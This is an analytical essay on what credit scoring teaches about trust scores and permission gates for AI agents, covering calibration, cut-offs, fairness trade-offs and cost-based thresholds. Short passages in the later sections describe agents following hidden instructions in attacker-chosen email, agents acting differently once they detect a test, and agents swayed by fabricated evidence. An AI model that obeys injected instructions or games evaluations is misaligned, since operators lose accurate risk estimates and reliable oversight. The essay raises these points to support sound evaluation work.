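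FICO and VantageScore can give the same person different scores. In *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* (Once, 2026), an executive at a large lender says he or she has seen many borrowers with a FICO score of around 642 and a VantageScore of 708. Since the same table of fees now applies to both scores, the higher one can save such a borrower thousands of dollars. Other borrowers lose, and a loan originator quoted in the same article expects people with long credit histories to score lower on VantageScore.

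A lender that compares both scores and submits the higher one will, on average, make its borrowers look safer than they are. If both scores measured the same risk and had independent errors with a standard deviation of 30 points, the higher score would be about 17 points too high on average. The real figure is probably lower, because both models use the same files and will share some errors. Hood also expects agents to have scores from several providers, but leaves the choice of provider to whoever relies on the score. That is safer than letting the agent's owner choose, because the relying party bears the consequences.

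Fannie Mae no longer uses the score as a fixed cut-off. Its underwriting software used to require a score of at least 620, but for new applications from 16 November 2025 it instead assesses information from the credit report and the loan application together (Fannie Mae, *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes*, 2025). Freddie Mac made a similar change earlier that year, according to WTOP's *Fannie Mae Drops Minimum FICO Score Requirement* (2025). Lenders must still order the scores.

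### The 620 cut-off

Economists have also used credit scores to study how a cut-off changes the behaviour of the people who apply it. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig (2010) looked at securitised subprime mortgages from the years before the 2008 financial crisis. A rule of thumb in that market made a loan much easier for lenders to sell if the borrower scored 620 or above. Borrowers at 619 and 621 are nearly alike, so a sudden change in defaults at 620 probably comes from a difference in how lenders treated them.

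The study concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave little proof of income. The number of these loans roughly doubled at the cut-off score of 620. Loans just above it defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often than loans just below, although their higher scores should have made them slightly safer. The researchers concluded that lenders who expected to sell a loan made less effort to check what the score leaves out, such as whether the borrower's job was secure. Loans with full documentation showed no such pattern.

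Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accepted that defaults jump at the 620 cut-off but disputed the cause. They argued that lenders adopted 620 as a screening rule because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines called for closer checks on applicants below it. They also found jumps in default among loans whose chances of being sold did not change at the cut-off. Keys, Seru and Vig had argued in 2012 that the private subprime market has to be studied separately, and that the link with securitisation holds there.

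The design provides strong evidence that the cut-off mattered, but much weaker evidence about why. Under either explanation, lenders examined applicants just below 620 more carefully than those just above, and the less careful checks let through worse loans. An operator who reviews the logs only of agents scoring below 700 could get the same result, with agents scoring 705 causing more harm than agents scoring 695.

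### Thin files

Two people may have the same credit score based on very different amounts of information. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) uses the credit files of 50 million Americans to measure how much this matters for mortgage applicants. Rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, so the paper checks whether they defaulted on other debts, such as car loans.

In the study, VantageScore 3.0 predicted default 7 to 9 per cent less well for minority and low-income applicants than for others. The measure was the area under the curve, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter below a randomly chosen person who paid. In a separate estimate, from a model of how lenders approve loans, the random error in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores.

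Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group and tried machine learning on hundreds of facts from the files, but the gap in accuracy hardly narrowed. Differences in the files, such as few loans or a short history, explained about half of it. The researchers calculate that equally precise scores would cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. That figure depends on the assumptions in their lending model, so it is less certain than the measured difference in accuracy.

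FICO says independent research has shown that its scores are not unfair to minorities or to people with little credit history. This position and the opposing one can both be true, because a score can be right on average about a group and still be wrong more often about its individual members than about people in other groups. An accurate average does not help a reliable borrower with little credit history whose own score is wrong.

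FICO does not score people with the thinnest credit files. To get a score, a person needs at least one account that has been open for six months and one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. FICO defends this kind of rule with a study of people whose files held only unpaid collections or adverse public records. Only 18.8 per cent of them had enough repayment history over the next two years to count as good or bad payers. Those people had probably passed extra checks to get credit, so a formula based on them would make the other 81.2 per cent look too safe. The statistical argument is sound, though FICO also has a commercial reason to make it, because VantageScore promotes its model as a way to assess people with limited histories.

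Microsoft's toolkit, by contrast, gives every new agent a score of 500, so a new agent can have the same score as one with a long, mixed record. Even a perfect record shows little if it is short. An agent that has made ten payments without an error could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After 10,000 payments without an error, the upper limit is 0.03 per cent.

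Thin files also tend to stay thin, because people who can't get credit can't build a record of repaying it. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis". A gate that bars agents below 700 from making payments has the same effect, since those agents never get a payment record, good or bad, and the operator never learns whether barring them was right.

### Credit data in car insurance and hiring

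American car insurers use credit files too, but they generally use scores built to predict insurance claims. In *Credit-Based Insurance Scores*, the Federal Trade Commission (2007), the US consumer protection agency, studied more than two million policies from five insurers. People with lower scores made more claims and cost their insurers more, even after the agency accounted for other facts that insurers use to set prices.

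Using the scores raised the average predicted risk of African American customers by 10 per cent and of Hispanic customers by 4.2 per cent. When the agency controlled for race, ethnicity and income, the increases were 8.9 and 3.5 per cent, which suggests that the scores worked only to a small extent as a proxy for race. The agency tried to build a score that predicted claims just as accurately with smaller differences between groups, but could not.

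This is good evidence that credit data predict claims, because insurers record every claim they pay. It doesn't explain why someone who misses card payments would have more accidents. The insurers also supplied the data voluntarily, a weakness that agency commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour criticised in her dissent.

Evidence for credit checks in hiring is much weaker. Employers may look at an applicant's credit report, but it comes without a FICO score, and each employer decides what a missed payment shows. *Do Job Applicant Credit Histories Predict Performance Appraisal Ratings or Termination Decisions?* (Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer, 2012) found that credit history predicted neither among 178 employees. Jeremy Bernerth and colleagues (2012) studied 142 employees and found that those with higher credit scores got better performance ratings from their supervisors. But the scores did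 not predict misconduct at work, which many employers hope a credit check will predict. Both samples are too small to settle the matter.

Several states have banned most credit checks in hiring, and economists disagree about who gained. Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag's *No More Credit Score* (2016) found that employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest scores. It also found that employers began to ask for more education and experience, and that black workers did relatively worse. Alexander Bartik and Scott Nelson's *Deleting a Signal* likewise found that bans made it harder for black job-seekers to find work, apparently because employers' other ways of judging applicants were less accurate for them. Leora Friedberg, Richard Hynes and Nathaniel Pattison's *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?* found that unemployed people with money troubles found jobs faster after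 a ban.

These findings concern different groups, so they don't contradict each other outright. But they all depend on comparing states that passed bans with states that didn't, and most bans exempt many jobs. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie et al., 2020) uses a cleaner comparison. Bankruptcy records disappear from credit files after a fixed number of years, and people's scores then jump. Their borrowing rose, but their employment and earnings hardly changed. A bad credit report therefore seems to matter little for finding work for the average person with a past bankruptcy, though it may still matter at the firms that check.

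Credit data proved useful in insurance after people fitted it to claims. Nobody has done the same for most jobs. An agent's record of reading files might also help predict its payment mistakes, but someone would first have to compare the two.

### The SCHUFA judgment

In the European Union, a company that produces a score can be legally responsible for the decision that follows from it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly serious effects if it rests solely on automated processing. In the case that tested this, a lender refused an applicant, OQ, a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and argued that the lender had made the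 decision.

The EU Court of Justice disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bureau would not count as the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the bureau had calculated the score. Such a score is therefore allowed only on one of the legal grounds in Article 22, such as explicit consent or a law that authorises it, and with safeguards for the person concerned.

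The court went further in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court ruled that the applicant was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company had used their data. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the scoring company claims trade secrecy, it must show the protected information to the authority or court, which then weighs that secrecy against the applicant's right to an explanation.

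The GDPR protects people, so an agent has no rights under these rulings, but the court's reasoning applies well to agents. A gate that automatically blocks every agent below 700 draws on the score about as strongly as possible. Under Hood's draft, the owner of a wrongly blocked agent may find that the relying party can't explain the score and the issuer doesn't have to. The court closed this gap for borrowers.

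### How far the comparison with agents holds

Hood writes that the infrastructure of credit bureaus "transfers naturally" to agents. The biggest difficulty is getting data on outcomes. A lender knows how much a borrower owes and when, so it notices a missed payment at once. If an agent leaks a customer's data, its operator may find out months later or never. Serious harm may also be rare. If one payment in 10,000 goes wrong, a provider needs about ten million payments to collect a thousand bad outcomes. Payments are still probably the best place to start, because companies already record reversed and disputed transactions. A provider could build a score for payments by fitting its weights to those records, as FICO does with defaults.

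Companies that use agents would also lack the dispute rights that borrowers have. US law requires both the bureau and the company that supplied the information to correct errors in a credit file, and FICO (2017) gives 30 days as the usual limit for a bureau's investigation. Hood lists dispute resolution among the things that bureaus could bring to agents. But the law gives these rights to individual consumers, so a company whose agent had a false violation on its record would depend on its contract with the provider. The company might also struggle to prove its case. A borrower can show a bank statement, but the log that would clear an agent may belong to the organisation that reported the violation. During a 30-day investigation, a gate could block the agent thousands of times.

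Agents are easier to identify than borrowers in one respect. FICO acknowledges that incomplete or inaccurate data can put one person's accounts in another person's file. Signed identifiers make it much harder to confuse two agents.

FICO's two snapshots depend on the borrower being the same person in both, but an agent's owner can replace its model overnight and keep the identifier. Under Microsoft's default decay, an agent at 900 that goes offline for ten hours while its owner installs a new model comes back at 880, a score that the old model earned. If the provider resets the score instead, every update leaves the agent with little history, and owners have a reason to put off updates, including ones that fix security flaws. A provider could carry over part of the record, but it would need evidence of how much conduct usually changes from one version to the next. A model update might also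 change the conduct of every agent that runs on that model in one night, which doesn't happen with the habits of millions of borrowers.

Agents have a large advantage over borrowers because they can be tested many times before they handle real money. A provider can run a new version through thousands of simulated payments, whereas a bank can't lend to the same person a thousand times to see what happens. The provider can also pool the records of agents that share a model, instructions and tools. If agents behave in those tests as they do in real use, a new version could start with a long track record.

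## Calibration: whether a score means the same risk everywhere

A lender can translate a credit score into a default rate because analysts have compared scores with defaults. To interpret an agent's score the same way, we would need to know how often agents with a score of 700 cause harm. A score is calibrated if the risk it implies matches the rate at which harm occurs. For example, if 1,000 payments each have a calibrated risk score of 5 per cent, about 50 of them should go wrong.

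Ranking is separate from calibration. A score ranks well if the actions that go wrong usually have a higher stated risk than the ones that don't. The usual measure is the area under the curve, which Blattner and Nelson used for credit scores. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 payments. Careful agents make 500 of them, and 10 of those (2 per cent) go wrong. Careless agents make the other 500, and 50 of those (10 per cent) go wrong. The table compares three scores.

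| Score | Stated risk, careful agents | Stated risk, careless agents | Area under the curve | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated | 10% | 50% | 0.68 | 0.1380 |
| Uniform | 6% | 6% | 0.50 | 0.0564 |
| Accurate | 2% | 10% | 0.68 | 0.0548 |

The exaggerated score ranks the payments exactly as well as the accurate one, but it overstates every risk fivefold. An operator could use it to choose the safer agent, but not to decide whether a payment's expected loss is acceptable. The uniform score is perfectly calibrated, since 6 per cent of all payments go wrong, but an operator can't use it to tell a careful agent from a careless one.

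### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score in the last column is the average of (stated risk − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the payment goes wrong and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey of how agents estimate their own reliability, recommend reading it in the parts that Murphy identified in 1973:

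Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate term

Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated risk and the actual rate. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's actual rate and the overall rate, so it is higher when a score separates risky payments from safe ones. The base-rate term is the overall rate times one minus that rate, which no score can change. For the exaggerated score, the sum is 0.0832 − 0.0016 + 0.0564 = 0.1380. The accurate score has the same resolution and no calibration error.

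When harm is rare, telling agents apart barely improves the total. The accurate score's total is only 3 per cent better than the uniform score's. A score that gave every payment zero risk would get 0.06, far better than the exaggerated score, although it would be useless for ranking. An issuer should therefore publish the parts as well as the total. Many studies of agents also report expected calibration error, the average unsquared gap between stated and actual rates. It is 24 percentage points for the exaggerated score and zero for the other two.

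Training can improve calibration much more than ranking. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state at every step how likely it was to finish its task, and rewarded it according to the outcome. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The area under the curve, which measures ranking, rose by only 0.05 to 0.10 in the first three steps. The trained agent could tell from the start which tasks it would probably fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, which a gate must do to decide whether a particular attempt should continue.

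An agent's stated confidence may also be a poor guide to its actions. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) describes agents that received fabricated evidence about things nobody could know. Their stated probabilities moved by 3 points, while their decisions moved by 48. An operator who audited only the probabilities would have missed the change in decisions.

### Converting points to odds

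Lenders often want a number that is easier to read than a probability but still has one behind it. A common scorecard formula does this:

score = offset + (points to double the odds ÷ ln 2) × ln(odds)

The odds are the number of good outcomes for each bad one. If the builder decides that 600 points should mean odds of 30 to 1 and that every 20 points should double the odds, the multiplier is 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 28.9, and the offset is about 502. A score of 660 is three doublings above 600, so it means odds of 240 to 1. The risk of a bad outcome is then one in 241, or 0.4 per cent, compared with 3.2 per cent at 600.

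The logarithm also determines how many points each fact adds or subtracts. If two facts are independent, their effects on the odds multiply, so their effects on the score add. Suppose agents that go on to cause harm are four times as likely as other agents to have a violation in their logs. A violation then divides the odds by four and lowers the score by 40 points, whatever the score was before. The builder needs records of harm to find this ratio.

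Most agent scores aren't linked to the probability of a bad outcome. KYA's trust score, for example, deducts a fixed number of points for each kind of misbehaviour, but its designer chose those numbers without fitting them to any outcome. An agent at 80 has a better record under the rules than an agent at 70, but the operator can't tell how much less risky it is, or whether it is less risky at all. Microsoft's running average isn't linked to a probability either.

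Sato's draft comes closer, because one of its five values compares the confidence an agent declares with whether the policy software then permits the action. But an agent that declares 90 per cent confidence and gets permission 90 per cent of the time earns the top mark, even if some of the permitted actions leak data. AgentAudit attaches a confidence value to each module's score. Nag and colleagues estimate this value from the agreement between exact checks, text similarity and judge models. That agreement is useful to know, but the methods may all be wrong.

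An operator who does have outcomes can repair an existing score. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, to past results:

ln(odds) = a + b × score

This is the scorecard formula in reverse. As long as b is positive, every agent keeps its place in the ranking and only the stated risks change. *NEXUS* (2026) applies the method to a model that rates an agent's plan on nine features, such as its length and whether any step is irreversible. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error about 6.5-fold. This is good evidence for the repair, but the test set was about 64 synthetic plans, so the result is weak evidence about the risk of real ones.

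*ProbGuard* (2026) instead estimates the chance of a specific event, that a response in progress will end up unsafe. It has a model finish the same partial response many times and counts how many endings a judge considers unsafe. An operator could do something similar with simulated payments.

### Reads and payments at the same score

Even a score tied to a proper probability can be wrong about every action it covers. Suppose agents that share a score corresponding to a 2 per cent risk carry out 1,000 actions.

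| Action class | Actions | Went wrong | Actual rate | Stated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File reads | 900 | 9 | 1% | 2% |
| Payments | 100 | 11 | 11% | 2% |
| All actions | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2% |

The score is perfectly calibrated overall, so an auditor who checked only the overall rate would find nothing wrong. But the risk it predicts is twice the true risk for reads and less than a fifth of the true risk for payments. If a bad payment costs $1,000, the operator expects to lose $20 per payment but loses $110 on average.

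The overall rate also depends on the mix of work. If the agents switch to half reads and half payments, it rises to 6 per cent, although they are no better or worse at either. A score that was calibrated in March can therefore be badly wrong in April if the agents' work changes.

Results from one cybersecurity benchmark suggest that the type of task can matter more than the agent. BountyBench records how often ten agents succeed at detecting, exploiting and patching software flaws. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a test in which each of the 30 success rates is hidden in turn and predicted from the others. The average for the task type had a correlation of 0.79 with the hidden rate, while the agent's average had a correlation of −0.42. The negative sign is probably an artefact, because when the hidden rate belongs to the easiest task type, the agent's other two rates come from harder ones.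 Even so, the agent's average alone would have been a poor predictor of the hidden rate. These rates also measure success rather than harm.

Averaging over time causes the same problem. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that pooling results over the whole run could hide overconfidence in the later stages, so they want calibration checked separately at each stage.

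They also prove that calibrated risks for single steps don't determine the risk of a whole task. Suppose each of 40 actions in a payment process is correctly rated as having a 1 per cent chance of failing, and any one failure makes the whole process fail. The process fails 33 per cent of the time if the failures are independent, 1 per cent if they always happen together, and 40 per cent if no two ever happen together.

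Builders who want one confidence score for a whole run must again choose how to combine the scores from its steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares using the last step's confidence, the average across steps, and the lowest. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) instead fit a model to features of the entire run, because agents are often overconfident when they fail.

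### Multicalibration

The formal remedy for the reads-and-payments problem is multicalibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* to protect groups of people from poorly calibrated predictions. The builder lists the groups that matter, which may overlap, and the stated risk must be within a tolerance α of the actual rate in every group. For agents, the groups could include payments, actions that follow an email from a stranger, and actions by agents on a new model.

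The algorithm starts with any set of predictions. It looks for a group and a stated risk where the actual rate differs from that risk by more than α, moves those predictions towards the actual rate, and repeats this until no such case remains. In the example, it would move reads to 1 per cent and payments to 11 per cent. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that these corrections barely reduce overall accuracy.

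However, the corrected predictions depend on the action as well as the agent. The same agent now has a 1 per cent risk when it reads a file and an 11 per cent risk when it pays somebody. A single score per agent can't be calibrated for both actions unless they are equally risky, though separate scores for each action can still use the same scale.

The other cost is data. The amount that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove sufficient grows with

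log(number of groups) ÷ (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

where γ is the smallest group's share of all the data. If payments fall from 10 per cent of actions to 1 per cent, this guarantee needs about 32 times as much data. Later algorithms need less. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, if the list of groups can grow as the tolerance shrinks, the best possible method needs data in proportion to 1 ÷ ε³, where ε is the permitted error. Ordinary calibration needs 1 ÷ ε². Halving the error therefore takes about eight times the data instead of four, leaving aside slower-growing factors. With a fixed list of groups, the cost falls back to 1 ÷ ε².

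A company with a fixed list of twenty action classes can, in theory, calibrate its score for each class, but it needs enough records from each one. Estimating an 11 per cent failure rate for payments at a single score to within 2 percentage points takes about 940 payments with that score. If one in ten actions with that score is a payment, the company has to wait for about 9,400 such actions.

Whether a score passes also depends on how error is measured. The 2026 proof weights each group's error by the group's size. Payments are a tenth of the actions, so their 9-point error counts as 0.9 points, and the original score would pass with a tolerance of 1 point. Under the 2017 definition, which measures the error inside each group, the score would fail. An operator who buys a score described as "multicalibrated" should ask which measure the seller means.

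### How much a clean record supports

Many agents have no recorded violations at all, which leaves nothing to fit a formula to. A clean record still limits how high the true rate can be. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p on each action, and the actions are independent, the chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

95 per cent upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

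because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So 300 clean actions support the claim "below 1 per cent". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figure as 299. The rule slightly overstates the bound for small samples. For 20 clean trials it gives 15 per cent, while the exact calculation in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives 13.9.

Sato's draft allows software to recommend more authority for an agent after 20 sessions if the agent's scores are high enough. But an agent that caused no harm in those 20 sessions could still cause harm in one session out of seven on average. This is a strong reason to require a person to approve the increase, as the draft also does.

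The bound applies separately to each kind of action. If all 900 reads and 100 payments in the earlier example had gone well, the bound would be 0.3 per cent for the pooled record but 3 per cent for payments alone. The rule also assumes that the actions are independent, and 300 identical payments to the same supplier are closer to one observation than to 300.

A clean test record quickly becomes uninformative as harms get rarer. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a given harm rate and half that rate, on a test of 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1 per cent, a clean result is 1.4 times as informative as a single failure. If it is 0.1 per cent, a single failure is 1.7 times as informative as a clean result. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials wouldn't halve the odds that the higher rate is correct.

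The conclusions a test record supports also depend on how many attempts the agent will get. An agent with a true error rate just under 1 per cent that makes 1,000 payments a day will get nearly ten wrong each day on average. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of repeated attempts for dangerous tasks with several stages. Suppose an agent fails all ten tests at each of four stages, and the evaluator wants 97.5 per cent confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 per cent. The record supports that conclusion for up to 169 attempts, by their analytic bound, if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

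### When an old record stops applying

All these bounds describe actions like the ones in the record. According to *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an operator can use old logs to judge a changed agent only if, apart from the declared change, the model, the tools and the users behave as they did when the logs were made. A supplier that updates a model without changing its name breaks this condition, and the operator may not notice.

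After a declared model update, the operator can keep the parts of the record that still apply. Zhao and colleagues propose running the new model on the logged inputs and keeping the old outcome wherever the new model takes the same actions as the old one from beginning to end. For the other cases, the operator needs fresh runs, similar cases from the log, or a worst-case assumption.

In sandbox experiments, 7,200 recorded runs were not enough to determine whether to adopt either of two gates that refuse a risky action and let the agent try again. The log contained no refusals, so it didn't show what the agent would do after one. The researchers then reran only the runs that each gate would have interrupted, starting from saved states. This led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent.

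If an agent has just been given a payment tool and has never made a payment, the upper bound on its failure rate for payments is 100 per cent, however many files it has read without a mistake.

Attackers make a measured failure rate less reliable than updates do, because they choose the inputs. An agent might follow hidden instructions in one email out of 5,000, and an attacker who finds that email can send it every day. The agent's failure rate is then close to 100 per cent on the attacker's mail, though still 0.02 per cent on ordinary mail. Kaur notes more generally that a harm rate always depends on who is trying to cause the harm, how they try, and how the evaluator counts it, as well as on the model.

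Agents can be tested with simulated payments, which is their big advantage over borrowers. A related weakness is that an agent may behave differently if it can tell that it is in a test. Zhao and colleagues found that merely telling the agent about a gate made the results a poor guide to its conduct in live runs.

### Equal error rates for different groups of agents

A score that is calibrated within every group can still produce very different errors in different groups. Suppose a score has only two values, a 10 per cent and a 50 per cent chance of causing harm this month, and both are correct in each of two groups. The gate blocks agents that score 50 per cent.

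| | Agents that read public email | Internal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agents that would cause harm | 300 | 140 |
| Agents the gate blocks | 500 | 100 |
| Harmless agents blocked | 250 of 700 (36%) | 50 of 860 (6%) |
| Harmful agents allowed | 50 of 300 (17%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |

Harmless email agents are six times as likely to be blocked as harmless internal agents, while harmful internal agents are nearly four times as likely to get through as harmful email agents.

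No cleverer formula can fully remove this conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider a score that is calibrated in two groups. They also want harmful members to have the same average score in both groups, and harmless members likewise. Let b be the share of a group that causes harm, h the average stated risk of its harmful members, and s that of its harmless members. Calibration makes the group's average stated risk equal to b:

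b × h + (1 − b) × s = b, so s = (b ÷ (1 − b)) × (1 − h)

The same h and s can satisfy both equations only if the groups have equal rates of harm, b, or prediction is perfect, with h equal to 1 and s equal to 0. Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar result in 2017 for yes-or-no decisions. If the people a test flags as high-risk are equally likely to reoffend in two groups with different overall rates of reoffending, the groups can't have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate unless prediction is perfect.

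Both results came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that rates criminal defendants. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk more often than white ones, and defenders showed that its scores were about equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg and colleagues don't say which property to give up.

The owners of agents may have a claim to fair treatment here, though the agents themselves do not. A company protecting its own systems should probably keep calibration, since its expected losses depend on the true risk of what it lets through. A marketplace that uses scores to decide which suppliers get work has more reason to care about error rates, because a small firm with harmless email agents would otherwise lose business because of what other firms' agents do.

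Calibration is also easy to achieve without telling agents apart. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that a predictor can be calibrated for a group by giving every member the group's average. A score of 30 per cent for all 1,000 email agents would be calibrated, but it would not distinguish the 700 harmless ones from the rest. Testing each agent's resistance to injected instructions would help to separate them, and the difference in error rates could shrink as the predictions got closer to perfect.

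## Thresholds, and whether one score can serve different kinds of action

With a calibrated score, an operator knows how likely an action is to go wrong, but still has to decide how much risk to accept. That depends on how useful the action is and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Deriving a threshold

Suppose an action brings a benefit B if it goes well and a loss L if it goes badly, and that it goes badly with probability p. Blocking it brings nothing. On average, allowing it brings

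(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is positive when B is greater than p × (B + L), so the gate should allow the action when

p < B ÷ (B + L)

If an email saves $10 of staff time but costs $90 to put right if it goes wrong, the threshold for sending it is a 10 per cent risk (10 ÷ 100). A payment that also saves $10 but loses $9,990 if it goes wrong has a threshold of 0.1 per cent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit, which is 9 for the email and 999 for the payment.

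That ratio is also the minimum odds of a good outcome the action needs. On the points scale described earlier, where 600 means odds of 30 to 1 and every 20 points double the odds, the email needs a score of about 565 and the payment about 701. If the possible loss doubles and the benefit stays the same, the threshold rises by 20 points. Operators can't do this calculation for a score of 700 in Microsoft's toolkit, because that score has no known link to a probability.

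Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version, in which blocking can also bring a gain or a loss. In his credit card example, refusing a fraudulent transaction is worth $20 to the bank because it may help to catch a criminal, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2 per cent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should then approve a $100 transaction if the risk of fraud is below 15.5 per cent, but a $10,000 transaction only if the risk is below 2.1 per cent. A single threshold for all transactions would therefore be too strict for small ones or too lax for large ones.

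Elkan also warns against measuring costs and benefits from different starting points. An operator who counts the $10 as a gain when the gate allows a good email and again as a loss when it blocks one would get a threshold of 18 per cent instead of 10.

Thresholds need adjusting when harm becomes more or less common overall. Elkan proves a formula for correcting a probability to match a new overall rate, provided that good and bad cases otherwise look the same as before. On the points scale, the correction is the same for every agent. If the overall rate of bad payments rises from 1 to 2 per cent, every score is about 20 points too high, so the operator can raise every threshold by the same amount.

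People's intuitive thresholds can be far from the formula's answer. Doctors face the same kind of decision when they suspect tuberculosis but can't confirm it. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study in which 242 health professionals in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh put the threshold for starting treatment at a 25 per cent probability of disease. When researchers put the professionals' own estimates of the harms into the formula, it gave 2 to 3 per cent. One likely reason is that doctors mind the harm they cause by treating a healthy person more than the harm they allow by not treating a sick one. Operators may have a similar bias, since a bad payment the gate let through is easier to blame on somebody than useful work it blocked.

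### Sending doubtful requests to a person

Many gates can also escalate a request to a human reviewer. Suppose a review costs $2, for about two minutes of someone's time, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. For the email, a review is better than allowing the request when p × L is more than $2, which means a risk above 2.2 per cent, and better than blocking it when (1 − p) × B is more than $2, which means a risk below 80 per cent.

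Real reviewers make mistakes. De Rooij and colleagues give formulas for an imperfect medical test, and the same reasoning works for an imperfect reviewer. The table includes the $2 cost and assumes that the imperfect reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad requests but rejects 5 per cent of good ones.

| Action | Reviewer | Allow without review if risk is below | Block without review if risk is above |
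|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Perfect | 2.2% | 80% |
| Email | Imperfect | 3.1% | 41% |
| Payment | Perfect | 0.02% | 80% |
| Payment | Imperfect | 0.03% | 0.74% |

Almost every payment is worth checking if the reviewer is perfect, but if the reviewer misses a tenth of bad payments, the operator should block any payment with a risk above 0.74 per cent without review. At a risk of 1 per cent, the reviewer would still approve a bad payment about once in every 1,000 reviews and lose $9,990. That averages about $10 per payment, which cancels the whole benefit. Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard for risky, high-stakes actions unless reviewers catch nearly all the bad actions.

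On the points scale, the imperfect reviewer should see email requests from agents scoring between about 513 and 601, and payment requests from agents scoring between about 643 and 738. An agent scoring 620 could send email freely but could not make payments. Separate thresholds on a single score can account for differences in stakes.

If a thousand email requests a day fell in the review band, reviewing them would cost $2,000 and take 33 hours of staff time each day. The band narrows as reviews get more expensive, and at $9 or more each, even a perfect reviewer is not worth using for these emails. Operators should still have someone check a few requests from agents above the band, since mortgage lenders seem to have examined borrowers just above the 620 cut-off less carefully than those just below it.

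### Two agents that one score can't serve

Separate thresholds fail when agents have opposite strengths. Agent X writes careful emails but often misreads invoices. Agent Y checks every invoice but sometimes emails the wrong person. The table shows how often each agent's actions go wrong and the highest error rate the operator accepts.

| | Agent X | Agent Y | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails that go wrong | 1% | 5% | 2% |
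| Payments that go wrong | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

If agent X should only send email and agent Y should only make payments, no pair of thresholds on a single trust score can enforce this. The operator needs an email threshold that X reaches and Y doesn't, which requires X to have the higher score. The operator also needs a payment threshold that Y reaches and X doesn't, which requires Y to have the higher score.

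This argument depends only on the order of the two scores. Different weights, a geometric mean or a cap may change which agent scores higher, but one of the two permissions will still be wrong.

Suppose each agent asks to send 100 emails and make 100 payments, and each action is worth $1 if it goes well. By the threshold formula, the limits of 2 per cent for email and 1 per cent for payments imply a loss of $49 for a bad email and $99 for a bad payment. On average, X's 100 emails and Y's 100 payments would each earn $50, while Y's emails would lose $150 and X's payments $900. The right permissions therefore earn $100. If X has the higher score, the operator does best by letting only X send email and nobody make payments, which earns $50. If Y has the higher score, the operator does best by letting only Y make payments and nobody send email, which also earns $50. In this example, a single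 score therefore earns at most half of what the right permissions would.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents in businesses, attaches trust to an agent's separate skills. In its example, a sales agent may assess potential customers on its own but may only draft contract terms, even during the same call. A single score could still handle this agent if every agent in the company found contracts harder than assessing customers, because contracts could then require a higher score. The single score fails only when another agent is fit for contracts but not for assessing customers.

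Such reversals happen, at least in rankings. In Petrova and Burden's tests, Anthropic's models scored higher than OpenAI's overall but lower on robustness. Whether a reversal affects permissions depends on the operator's limits. If the operator accepted a 6 per cent error rate for emails, both X and Y could send them but only Y could make payments, so a score that put Y first would work.

### When one score is enough

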